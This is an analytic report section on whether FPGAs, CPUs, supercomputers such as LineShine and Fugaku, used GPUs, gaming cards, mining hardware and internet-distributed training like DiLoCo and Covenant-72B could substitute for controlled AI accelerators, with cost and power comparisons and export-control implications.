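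Positron's *Software & Systems Overview* prices an Atlas at $175,000 and an Nvidia server with eight H100s at $309,000. It reports that, with eight simultaneous users, Atlas generates 152 tokens a second per user on Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, and the Nvidia server 47. The comparison seems uneven, given how fast each system can read its memory. Atlas's eight Agilex chips can read about 6.6 terabytes a second from HBM. At 152 tokens a second, that allows at most 43 gigabytes per token, or about five bits per weight, so Atlas must have used heavily compressed weights or a technique that predicts several tokens at once. The H100s can read 27 terabytes a second, enough for 190 tokens a second per user even with 16-bit weights, well above the reported 47.

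A second comparison uses Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights at 16 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Positron AI says its Atlas accelerator beats Nvidia H200 on inference* reports the company's figures of 280 tokens a second per user at 2,000 watts for Atlas, and 180 at 5,900 watts for a server with eight H200s. But this model fits easily on one H200, which could in theory read its weights 300 times a second. A buyer would put a separate copy on each GPU and use each copy to serve many users.

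The H100 server also has more than twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Atlas, and 15 times as much arithmetic speed. Atlas makes sense when a few users need very fast answers. Jump Trading, a financial firm, found that Atlas responded about three times as fast as a comparable H100 system. This finding is better evidence than Positron's own tests, although Jump later invested in Positron.

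| System | Model | Bits per weight | Tokens a second per user | Power (watts) | Hardware price | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlightLLM, one U280 | Llama 2 7B | About 3.5 | 55 | 45 | $8,000 | V100S and A100 |
| SwiftKV-MHA, one U55C | Llama 2 7B | 4 | 81.5 | 34 | $4,747 | Other FPGAs |
| FlexLLM, one U280 | Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 144 | Up to 75 | $8,000 | A100 |
| LUT-LLM, one V80 | Qwen 3 1.7B | 2 | 1.1 to 1.5 times an A100 | Up to 190 | $9,495 | A100 and AMD MI210 |
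| Positron Atlas, eight Agilex 7s | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 280 | 2,000 | $175,000 | Eight H200s |

Oracle's cloud service uses Atlas commercially, according to Peddie (2026), in *Positron’s Asimov puts memory first*. But Positron is already moving to a fixed chip, Asimov, which is due in 2027 and uses the LPDDR memory found in smartphones instead of HBM. The company raised $875 million in September 2026 to bring Asimov to market, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*. Positron plans to release each new design first on FPGAs and then as a fixed chip.

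ElastixAI argues for staying with FPGAs for now. Its founders told All About Circuits (*ElastixAI Emerges From Stealth With FPGA Approach to Gen AI Supercomputing*) that a custom chip takes more than three years to reach production, and that mixture-of-experts models had forced several companies to redesign theirs. They claim costs 10 to 50 times lower than on Nvidia's B200, depending on the speed each user needs. That range fits the pattern in Positron's figures, since GPUs are least efficient when they serve a few users very quickly.

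### Training on FPGAs

Very few people have trained language models on FPGAs. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to limited on-chip memory, lower peak speed than the best GPUs, and training methods that change too quickly for custom circuits.

*Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first FPGA system to train transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The system replaces each large table of weights with several small ones that approximate it when multiplied together, so everything fits in less than 30 megabytes of on-chip memory. The uncompressed models took up 37 to 94 megabytes, so they had at most about 23 million weights. LongCat-2.0 has 70,000 times as many. The FPGA used as little as a quarter of the energy that an RTX 3090 gaming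 card used for the same compressed training, but there is little reason to use this method on a GPU for models so small. In *NeuronFabric*, Ukladchikov (2026) proposes a design that would also keep all of training on the chip, but has not yet tested it on an FPGA.

The table applies the yardstick run to two current FPGAs. The V80's speed is the peak that Intel, then Altera's owner, gave for the V80's chip family. The Agilex and H100 prices are based on Positron's figures for whole servers. The V80's price is the list price in AMD's *Data Center Accelerator Cards* and excludes the server.

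| | Altera Agilex 7 M | AMD V80 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 37 | 17.5 | 989 |
| Chips needed | 87,000 | 184,000 | 3,250 |
| Purchase price | $1.9 billion | $1.7 billion | $125 million |
| Power (megawatts) | 20 | 35 | 4.1 |
| HBM (terabytes) | 2,800 | 5,900 | 260 |

Even these numbers are generous to the FPGAs, because the V80's peak performance assumes a clock speed of about 800 megahertz, while the published designs run at 225 to 304. At the speed that He and colleagues achieved, the run would need about 607,000 V80s and cost $5.8 billion. Somebody would also have to write training software for a machine unlike any that exists. And the cluster would need at least ten times as much HBM as the H100s, which would make it more dependent on one of the main chokepoints.

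### Who makes FPGAs

AMD, which bought the FPGA company Xilinx in 2022, and Altera sell most of the world's FPGAs, including nearly all of the large ones. TSMC makes AMD's U280 at 16 nanometres and its V80 at 7, according to Zhang and colleagues. Intel makes Altera's Agilex 7 M on its Intel 7 process and joins the processor to the HBM with its own packaging technology. A buyer can therefore avoid TSMC by choosing the Altera chip, but the purchase would still fall under American jurisdiction and depend on the few companies that make HBM.

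China has several FPGA makers, including Fudan Microelectronics, Pango, Anlogic and Gowin. Their established products use older processes, commonly 28 nanometres for the larger chips, although Fudan has been developing a more advanced generation. Chinese foundries can make 28-nanometre chips without restricted lithography machines, so these FPGAs avoid the chokepoints, but they are very slow. Xilinx's largest 28-nanometre FPGAs had 3,600 arithmetic blocks. At 250 megahertz, a chip of that size does about 1.8 trillion operations a second, and the yardstick run would need about 1.8 million such chips.

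Such chips are more useful for testing designs. *openTPU*, published by FeSens, is an open-source accelerator that AI developed. It runs small Qwen models on a Kintex-7, a 28-nanometre Xilinx FPGA. A Chinese company could test a new accelerator on domestic FPGAs before paying a foundry to make it, as Positron does with Altera's FPGAs.

### Older controls and diversion to Russia

The Agilex 7 M, like the FPGAs scored earlier, is far below the limits of 3A090. According to Intel, it does 88.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 709.

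An older entry on the US control list, 3A001.a.7, covers FPGAs because of their military uses, such as radar and signal processing. It applies to chips with more than 700 digital input and output pins, or with serial links that together carry at least 500 gigabits a second in one direction. The 16 fastest links on the largest Agilex 7 M chips together carry 1,856 gigabits a second, so exporters need a licence to send these chips to China. A finished card containing such a chip may fall under a different entry. Until June 2020, an exception allowed exporters to ship many of the FPGAs covered by 3A001.a.7 to civilian buyers in China without a licence.

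Evidence from the war in Ukraine suggests that components get past such controls. In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies, and at least 80 of these were subject to US export controls. The recovered parts included Xilinx and Altera FPGAs. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee criticised AMD, Intel and two other chipmakers for weak oversight of their distributors.

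This is good evidence that a determined state can get small numbers of FPGAs, but weak evidence that it could get enough to train a large model. A missile needs only a few chips, many of them cheap models that distributors sell to thousands of customers. Russia had also bought some of the parts before 2022, when they were easier to buy legally. The yardstick run would take 87,000 of the most expensive FPGAs, and smugglers who could move that many would do far better to bring in 3,250 H100s.

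### What FPGAs offer each kind of actor

FPGAs give a state little useful computing power, but they let its engineers correct a chip design before using scarce factory capacity to make it. That could modestly speed up a domestic accelerator programme, and controls on large American FPGAs could slow such a programme down.

A company can use FPGAs to serve a few customers very quickly, or to support a new kind of model before fixed chips catch up. It gains little by using them to get around a shortage of GPUs. With 4-bit weights, LongCat-2.0 would fit in the memory of either four Atlas servers, which cost $700,000 in total, or two H100 servers, which cost $618,000 in total.

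A small private group can buy one FPGA card and run a model with 7 billion weights at a comfortable reading speed. But the $4,747 card in the SwiftKV experiment has half the memory bandwidth of an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU from 2020 that is much easier to program.

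## Training on CPUs and general-purpose supercomputers

Every server and laptop contains a CPU, and almost nobody tracks who owns these machines. The industry ships more than ten million servers a year, and many older ones are resold. If CPUs could train large models at a reasonable cost, controls on accelerators would be much less effective. Some writers on compute governance took this possibility seriously in the early 2020s, after a few experiments suggested that AI developers used GPUs more out of convenience than necessity.

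### How SLIDE skipped most of the arithmetic

The best-known of these experiments is *SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019), from Rice University and Intel. It trained a neural network 3.5 times as fast on a server with 44 CPU cores as on an Nvidia V100, then a leading GPU. The network recommended products from a catalogue of 670,000. It had a hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit for each product, so more than 99% of the arithmetic was in the output layer. But only a few thousand output units matter for any one input.

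SLIDE finds them by *locality-sensitive hashing*, which sorts lists of numbers into buckets so that similar lists tend to share a bucket.

1. Before training, the program hashes the weights of each output unit and files the unit in a bucket in each of 50 tables.
2. When an input arrives, the program hashes it the same way and collects units from the matching buckets. Their weights resemble the input, so they are likely to respond strongly.
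3. The program computes only those units, about 3,000 of the 670,000, and treats the rest as zero.
4. It corrects only the weights between active units, and occasionally files the units again because their weights have changed.

SLIDE's method cut the arithmetic in the output layer by a factor of more than 200 without reducing the network's progress per training step. The speed came from the method rather than the CPU, since ordinary software on the same 44 cores took more than ten times as long. *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) made SLIDE another two to seven times faster by using newer features of Intel's chips. ThirdAI, a start-up that grew out of this research, later announced that it had trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on CPUs.

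The method did not spread to transformers, whose weights are distributed differently across layers. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the output layer holds only about 1.5% of the weights, so skipping it completely would save very little. The other layers are much narrower, and far more than 0.5% of their units usually matter for each token. Large batches are another problem, because even if each token used a random 0.5% of the units, a batch of 4,000 tokens would use practically all of them. The chip would then have to read nearly every weight, and a GPU that has read the weights can do the full multiplication very quickly.

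Developers have adopted a form of sparsity that suits accelerators. Mixture-of-experts models such as LongCat-2.0 skip whole blocks of weights and use ordinary matrix multiplication for the remaining blocks.

### Fugaku and Sunway

Researchers in Japan and China have also trained models on CPUs, using supercomputers built for scientific simulation. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives the specifications of two of these machines. Japan's Fugaku has 158,976 CPUs with a combined 16-bit peak of 2.1 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), about the same as 2,100 H100s. China's new Sunway has 102,400 processors and a peak of 5.7 exaflops, or about 5,700 H100s.

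In May 2024 a Japanese group that included the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN released Fugaku-LLM, a language model with 13 billion weights. The group trained it from scratch on 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 of Fugaku's CPUs:

6 × 13 × 10^9 × 380 × 10^9 ≈ 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 0.3% of the yardstick run's compute. The CPUs had a combined peak speed equal to about 185 H100s, and even at that speed they would have needed at least 45 hours. Before training, the group had to make matrix multiplication on Fugaku six times faster. RIKEN's planned successor to Fugaku will combine CPUs with Nvidia GPUs.

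The figures from the Sunway supercomputer are much larger but are weaker evidence, because they come from tests of speed and capacity. In 2022 a Chinese team presented BaGuaLu, a training system that used 37 million of the machine's cores. It ran a model with 14.5 trillion weights at just over one exaflop, and the team calculated that the machine could hold a model with 174 trillion. The team did not train a model of either size to completion. At one exaflop, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 116 days.

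The team's later work used GPUs. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports another speed test, using a model with 1.04 trillion weights on 12,288 GPUs from an unnamed vendor. The cluster's peak speed of 5.9 exaflops is close to Sunway's, but it sustained about 2 exaflops, roughly twice as much as BaGuaLu had. Some of the difference probably comes from four more years of software development and a different model.

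### LineShine

China has nevertheless built another large machine without GPUs. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) ranks LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, as the world's fastest supercomputer. *CerebroSim* (2026), which describes a brain simulation on LineShine, reports 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each. An LX2 has 304 Arm cores, 32 gigabytes of HBM and 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Its designers put matrix units inside the CPU so it could do AI work without sending data to a separate GPU, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*.

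The TOP500 ranking is a poor guide to AI performance because it uses 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations need but AI training does not. An LX2 does 60 trillion 64-bit operations a second, nearly as many as the 67 trillion that Dongarra (2025) lists for an H100. At 16 bits, the LX2 is only about a quarter as fast as the H100. LineShine came fourth on TOP500's mixed-precision test with 7.9 exaflops. That is less than half the score of El Capitan, an American machine that gets over 99% of its performance from GPUs, according to Argonne National Laboratory (2026). In *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, Harold attributes LineShine's first place in the main ranking to "scale, not AI efficiency".

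Researchers have used the LineShine supercomputer to train at least two scientific models. One, with 6.3 billion weights, compresses satellite data. It trained at 1.54 exaflops on 40,960 processors, or 16% of their peak, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*. The other predicts the forces between atoms. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* that its training reached 1.2 exaflops with 32-bit numbers, or 24% of peak. They reached that speed with a version with 11.5 billion weights, but fully trained only one with 1.09 billion.

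Zhou and colleagues also had to tune their software heavily. Their changes made the largest model run five times as fast on LineShine, but only 2.9 times as fast on a Chinese supercomputer with 45,056 GPU-type accelerators, so the untuned program had evidently wasted more of the CPUs' capacity than of the accelerators'. The GPU-type machine's peak 16-bit speed is about 21 exaflops, twice LineShine's, so CPUs are not even China's best supercomputing option for AI.

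At 1.54 exaflops, LineShine would take 75 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. It could therefore complete the yardstick run in time if a language model used the processors as efficiently as the satellite model did, but no developer appears to have released a large language model trained on LineShine. The run would use about 69 gigawatt-hours of electricity, nearly eight times as much as on H100s. At eight US cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost around $5.5 million, which a state could easily afford.

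LineShine avoids American chips but still depends on chokepoints in the chip supply chain. It contains about 1,450 terabytes of HBM, more than five times as much as the 3,250 H100s in the yardstick. The Shenzhen centre has not disclosed who designed the LX2. Tom's Hardware notes that the analyst Jon Peddie attributes it to Huawei, and a technical description by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists Huawei's mathematics and communication software among the system's tools. If a Chinese foundry makes the LX2, the chip probably competes with Huawei's Ascend accelerators for advanced wafers. The United States put the Shenzhen centre on its Entity List in April 2021, which evidently did not prevent it from building LineShine.

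### A server CPU against an H100

Commercial CPUs now have matrix units as well. *CUTEv2* (2026) reports that Intel, Arm, IBM and designers using the open RISC-V standard have introduced matrix instructions. The table compares Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P with the LX2 and the H100. For the Xeon, it gives the speed at its base clock and Intel's 2025 list price.

| | Xeon 6980P | LX2 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
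| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 262 | 241 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 0.84 | 4 | 3.35 |
| Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, at 40% of peak | 12,300 | 13,300 | 3,250 |
| Price of those chips | $153 million, without servers | Not published | $125 million, with servers |
| Power (megawatts) | 6.1, without servers | 12.4, whole system | 4.1, with servers |
| Chips needed at LineShine's 16% of peak | 31,500 | 34,200 | |

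CPUs are closer to GPUs in peak speed than their reputation suggests. The Xeon's peak speed is more than a quarter of the Nvidia H100's and higher than the Nvidia H20's.

In practice, a cluster of Xeons would probably fall well short of 40% utilisation. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs, while a fast network card gives a CPU about 50. LineShine's network provides about 100 per processor, and the satellite model still reached only 16% of peak. At 16% utilisation, the Xeons alone would cost about $390 million. A large internet company could pay this, but Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would cost less even if both chips reached the same utilisation. At 40% of peak, the Ascends would cost about $88 million.

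The CPUs already in wide use are far weaker, because most have no matrix units, which Intel added to its server chips in 2023. The 44-core server that ran SLIDE can do about 3.4 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so the yardstick run would take about 950,000 such servers. A small group could not power that many servers or buy them, even second-hand.

### Running large models from ordinary memory

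CPUs are more useful for inference than for training, especially with mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but use only a small part of their weights for each token. At 4 bits per weight, LongCat-2.0 takes up 800 gigabytes, which is too much for the GPU memory of a server with eight H100s but fits in the ordinary memory of a server with two Xeon 6980Ps. Generating each token requires reading about 24 gigabytes of weights, and the two processors can read 1.7 terabytes a second, so one user could get at most 70 tokens a second.

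Real systems are slower. In early 2025 KTransformers, an open-source project from Tsinghua University, ran DeepSeek's R1 at about 14 tokens a second on two older Xeons and one gaming GPU. The Xeons stored and ran the experts, while the GPU handled attention. That is fast enough for one person reading the output, but slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens before it acts.

CPUs fall further behind GPUs when many people share a server or send long prompts, because arithmetic speed then matters more. Two Intel Xeon 6980P CPUs have less than 7% of the peak speed of eight H100 GPUs. Cloud companies still use CPUs for some inference. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Alibaba Cloud has advertised Intel's Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for inference, and the South Korean company Naver has replaced Nvidia GPUs with them for certain applications.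 In China, each accelerator that a CPU replaces becomes available for training.

### Whether CPUs need export controls

CSET found 13 Xeons that appear to exceed a threshold in 3A090, although the note to that entry doesn't mention CPUs. The result depends partly on which clock speed the exporter uses in the calculation. The 6980P has a TPP of 4,194 at its base clock speed. CSET instead uses the speed that all cores can reach together. For this chip that is 3.2 gigahertz, which gives a TPP of about 6,700 and would move it from the milder class into the stricter one. CSET recommends that BIS issue guidance on the calculation.

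The main argument for controlling CPUs with matrix units is that they add to China's inference capacity and free accelerators for training. CSET expects Intel and AMD to respond quickly by selling China versions with the matrix units disabled. Those versions would still run ordinary software, so the control might achieve its aim at a modest cost. CSET worries more that even a narrow rule would make Chinese customers fear losing access to other American processors and switch to domestic ones. Intel earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2023, and Chinese suppliers already have comparable technology. *SMEPilot* (2026) notes that newer versions of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 server CPU support Arm's matrix instructions, as do recent laptop and phone chips from Apple, MediaTek and Qualcomm. A ban on the instructions would therefore affect a large part of consumer electronics.

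If a broad restriction is meant to preserve a lead, the efficiency gap makes it unnecessary for training. A run the size of xAI's Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take nearly 1.6 million Xeons at LineShine's utilisation. The processors would cost around $20 billion and draw almost 800 megawatts. A state or a rich company could still do a single run of 10^25 FLOP on CPUs, but Chinese developers can already do runs of that size on accelerators.

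BIS could still cover the CPUs that most resemble accelerators without affecting ordinary servers. It could, for example, name CPUs in 3A090 only if they combine matrix units with HBM, which CSET says very few CPUs contain. The LX2 would qualify, since its 8-bit speed of 960 trillion operations a second gives it a TPP of 7,680. This rule would let BIS stop a foreign foundry from making similar chips, but would have little effect on production inside China.

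## Older data-centre chips, gaming cards and mining hardware

Export rules mostly affect unsold chips. Millions of GPUs are already in data centres, offices and homes, and many are resold with no official record. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) describes a trading platform that began matching buyers and sellers of used GPUs in July. If buyers could cheaply assemble old chips into large clusters, controls on new chips would not stop them.

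Old chips can train large models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, and reportedly trained GPT-4 on the A100, released in 2020. Whether these chips are still worth using depends on their price, their electricity use and the links between them.

### What an H100's worth of old chips costs

Resale prices are uncertain. The figures in IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) are asking prices, not completed sales. Refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than used ones, according to Hashrate Index. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a new generation of chips lowers the price of old ones every 12 to 18 months. But strong demand for AI has lately offset this. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices for older GPUs recovered in 2026, when most observers had expected a steep fall.

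The table compares three older or cheaper chips with a used H100 and a new B200. The A100 and H100 prices are rough resale figures from Dataku, apparently from 2025, and the B200 price is Epoch AI's estimate. The V100 price is an assumption, and the price for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, is from its launch. The power figures include each chip's share of its server's power use, and the gaming card's share is also an assumption. The table uses an electricity price of eight US cents per kilowatt-hour.

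| | V100 | A100 | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 125 | 312 | 210 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 80 | 32 | 80 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Links (gigabytes a second) | 300 | 600 | 128 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Price per chip | $500 | $8,000–12,000 | $2,000 | $19,500 | $37,000 |
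| Chips per H100-equivalent | 7.9 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Price per H100-equivalent | $4,000 | $25,000–38,000 | $9,400 | $19,500 | $16,300 |
| Electricity per H100-equivalent, three years | $7,300 | $5,400 | $6,900 | $2,700 | $1,700 |
| Total | $11,200 | $31,000–43,000 | $16,400 | $22,200 | $17,900 |

At these prices, the A100 is already more expensive for training than a new B200. It would have to cost less than about $3,900 to match the B200. People still buy A100s because they can't get newer chips, or because they need memory more than arithmetic. An A100 costs $100 to $150 per gigabyte of memory, compared with about $206 for a B200, so buying an old A100 can make sense for inference.

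The V100 is nominally the cheapest, but electricity makes up almost two-thirds of its cost. It becomes more expensive than the B200 within three years if electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, and within five years at 11 cents. Grid connections are also scarce, and the V100 provides less computing power from each one. A 10-megawatt site could power B200s equivalent to about 12,600 H100s, but V100s equivalent to only 2,900. The V100 also lacks hardware support for bfloat16, the number format most developers now use in training, and Nvidia dropped support for the chip from new versions of its CUDA software in 2025.

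The yardstick run would need about 25,700 V100s, 10,300 A100s or 15,300 RTX 5090s. Large clusters of old chips would break down often. Even if V100s failed only as often as the H100s Meta used to train Llama 3, the V100 cluster would have an unplanned interruption about every two hours.

The RTX 5090 looks competitive with the B200 at its launch price, but shops have often charged far more, and it loses its advantage above about $2,300. Its links to other chips are also much weaker than those of the data-centre chips, because Nvidia no longer includes its fast NVLink connections on gaming cards.

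### Gaming cards in Chinese servers

Gaming cards are nevertheless attractive in China, where buyers can't freely import data-centre GPUs but face looser US rules on most gaming cards. In late 2023, Data Center Dynamics reported that Chinese factories had begun converting gaming GPUs for use in data centres. Retail cards have bulky coolers, so the factories move the processor and memory onto slimmer cards that fit side by side in a server. Nvidia was thought to have prioritised shipments of the RTX 4090 to China before the card came under US controls that October.

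Much of the evidence is anecdotal. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* traces the story to a forum user who had visited one factory. Custom PC put the number of converted cards at "hundreds if not thousands". TechRadar later described a video of similar work on RTX 5090s and put their number in the thousands.

10,000 RTX 4090s would have the 16-bit training speed of only about 1,670 H100s, half that of the yardstick cluster. The converted cards are better suited to inference, since many models fit in the memory of one or two of them. Tom's Hardware's *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators* reports that factories also convert the older RTX 3090, which has as much memory as the 4090 and is good enough for models that need memory more than speed. The 3090's TPP of about 2,270 is well within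 the exemption for gaming cards, although the article describes the card as banned from export to China.

### Mining hardware

Cryptocurrency mining has left behind a lot of hardware, but the machines that mine Bitcoin are useless for AI. A Bitcoin ASIC applies a scrambling function called SHA-256 twice to a short block of data and checks whether the result is below a target. If it isn't, the chip changes a counter in the data and tries again, trillions of times a second across a whole machine. The chip's wiring performs SHA-256's additions, bit shifts and logical operations in a fixed order. The chip has no multipliers for matrix arithmetic, nowhere to store a model's weights and no way to run a different program. Mining companies' buildings and power supplies are more useful, and companies such as IREN and Core Scientific have converted sites for AI by installing GPUs.

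People mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mostly on graphics cards until it abandoned mining in September 2022. Its mining function constantly used a large table in memory, which suited those cards. Just before mining ended, the network was making roughly 900 trillion mining attempts a second. An RTX 3080 gaming card can make about 100 million, so nine million of them could have done all the work. On paper, those cards would have the training speed of about 540,000 H100s, or 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

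That is an upper estimate, because many miners used older cards that have no matrix units. Gathering the cards would also be very hard. The yardstick run would take 54,000 RTX 3080s, each with only about 10 gigabytes of memory. Because mining moves little data, miners often connected each card to its computer by a single slow lane, so a buyer would have to install the cards in new machines. Even then, the links between those machines would be too slow for ordinary training.

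### Why slow links leave chips idle

When a model is too large for one machine, developers can split its matrices into slices and give each machine one slice. The machines must then exchange results after every multiplication. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate how large the slices must be. For a square slice *w* numbers wide, the arithmetic grows with *w*² but the data exchanged grows only with *w*, so wide slices spend relatively less time on communication. The machine stays busy if

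*w* ≥ 4*C* / 3*B*

where *C* is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do each second and *B* is how many numbers it can receive each second. For a server with eight H100s and a fast data-centre network, the minimum width is 26,400. A server with eight RTX 5090s on ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet would need slices 1.8 million numbers wide. Layers in large models are typically some tens of thousands of numbers wide at most, so the gaming cards would be idle about 99% of the time.

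Old data-centre chips don't have this problem if their owner keeps them in well-connected clusters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find the size at which data movement noticeably reduces utilisation. For dense models, that size was about 3 × 10^27 FLOP on V100s and 3 × 10^28 FLOP on A100s, both far above the yardstick.

The alternative to slicing the matrices is *data parallelism*. Each machine trains a complete copy of the model on different text, and the machines average their corrections after every step. This needs less communication, but still a lot. A model with 72 billion weights produces 288 gigabytes of corrections per step at 32 bits each, which would take almost four minutes to send over 10-gigabit Ethernet, while a well-equipped server can calculate the step in under a minute.

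### Training copies separately

Low-communication training reduces this traffic by letting the copies diverge for a while before synchronising them. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

1. Each site starts with the same weights and trains its copy on its own share of the text, for perhaps 30 or 100 steps.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the old ones. If a weight started at 1.00 and ended at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another, the differences are 0.10 and 0.06.
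3. The sites average the differences, which gives 0.08, and adjust the shared weight accordingly. In the simplest version it becomes 0.92. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of earlier adjustments.
4. Every site continues from the new shared weights.

In low-communication training, the sites communicate once per round instead of once per step. The main drawback is memory, because each site must hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, a server with eight V100s or eight RTX 5090s can hold at most 16 billion weights, and one with eight A100s can hold 40 billion. LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need about 100 of the V100 or RTX 5090 servers at each site, with fast links between them. Low-communication training can therefore connect distant clusters, but it doesn't make it possible to train very large models on scattered gaming PCs.

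### Covenant-72B

The largest public test of training over the internet used high-end hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, which participants trained on 1.1 trillion tokens in return for cryptocurrency. Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, worth about $300,000 in total. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 in each round.

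Each participant trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then sent a compressed update containing only the largest 1.6% of the changes, rounded to two bits each. The participant kept the rest for later rounds. A validator program tested whether updates improved the model and chose up to 20 per round, which let strangers cooperate without trusting one another.

Lidin and colleagues report that communication took only 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. They also state that no participant downloaded at more than 500 megabits a second, but participants probably had considerably faster connections. Their compression settings imply updates of about two gigabytes, and downloading 19 of these at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes.

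The resulting model was respectable by 2023 standards. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much data, though Llama 2 did better on several tests of common sense.

The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the yardstick. During the computing phase, the GPUs ran at about 24% of their peak 16-bit speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 320 participants with eight B200s each. Simply adding participants would not work well, though. Each would have to download some 630 gigabytes per round unless a central computer averaged the updates first. Extra text per step also improves the model less and less beyond a certain batch size, perhaps near the four million tokens that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume for large runs. Covenant's 20 participants already processed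 7.9 million tokens per step, and 320 would process 126 million.

### Google's mixed-chip run

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of the original method: every site has to wait for the slowest one. Instead, a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for stragglers and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, while the sites keep training. The system sends one twenty-fourth of the model at a time, which avoids sudden bursts of traffic.

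This makes it easier to combine different chips. In one experiment, four groups of Google's TPU v5p and four of its newer v6e trained a single model, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest. The model averaged 55.3% on a set of language tests with no chips idle, compared with 54.4% when every group waited for the others. Without the short wait for stragglers, the score fell to 51.4%.

But the model had only two billion weights and trained on 26 billion tokens. The yardstick cluster could do that much computing in about four minutes. Both types of TPU were fairly recent, and Google adjusted the number of chips in each group to even out their memory. The experiment is evidence that a company can add its previous generation of accelerators to a new training run, but only weak evidence about a mixture of V100s and gaming cards.

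Google has used the method on somewhat larger models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have been on those links. In simulations of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional methods.

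| Training run | Weights used per token | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's mixed TPUs | 2 billion | 26 billion | 3 × 10^20 | 0.003% |
| INTELLECT-1, trained over the internet in 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 10^25 | 100% |
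| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000% |

Training over the internet is growing quickly. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Large companies stand to gain more from these methods than volunteers do, because they already own big clusters in several places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes an Nvidia test that trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The main consequence for regulators is that a developer could split one large run among several sites, each too small to attract much attention or reach a registration limit.

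### How long the old stock matters

AI chips generally last several years, according to Epoch AI, though exact figures are disputed. SemiAnalysis notes that financial analysts have criticised some cloud companies for writing off their GPUs over six years. If chips last six years, the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 would go out of use by about 2028, and the H100s sold in 2024 by about 2030. Many old chips are still in use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 15,327 mentions of the A100 in research papers, roughly as many as a year earlier and more than the 9,823 for the H100 and H200. Mentions of the V100 fell by 34%.

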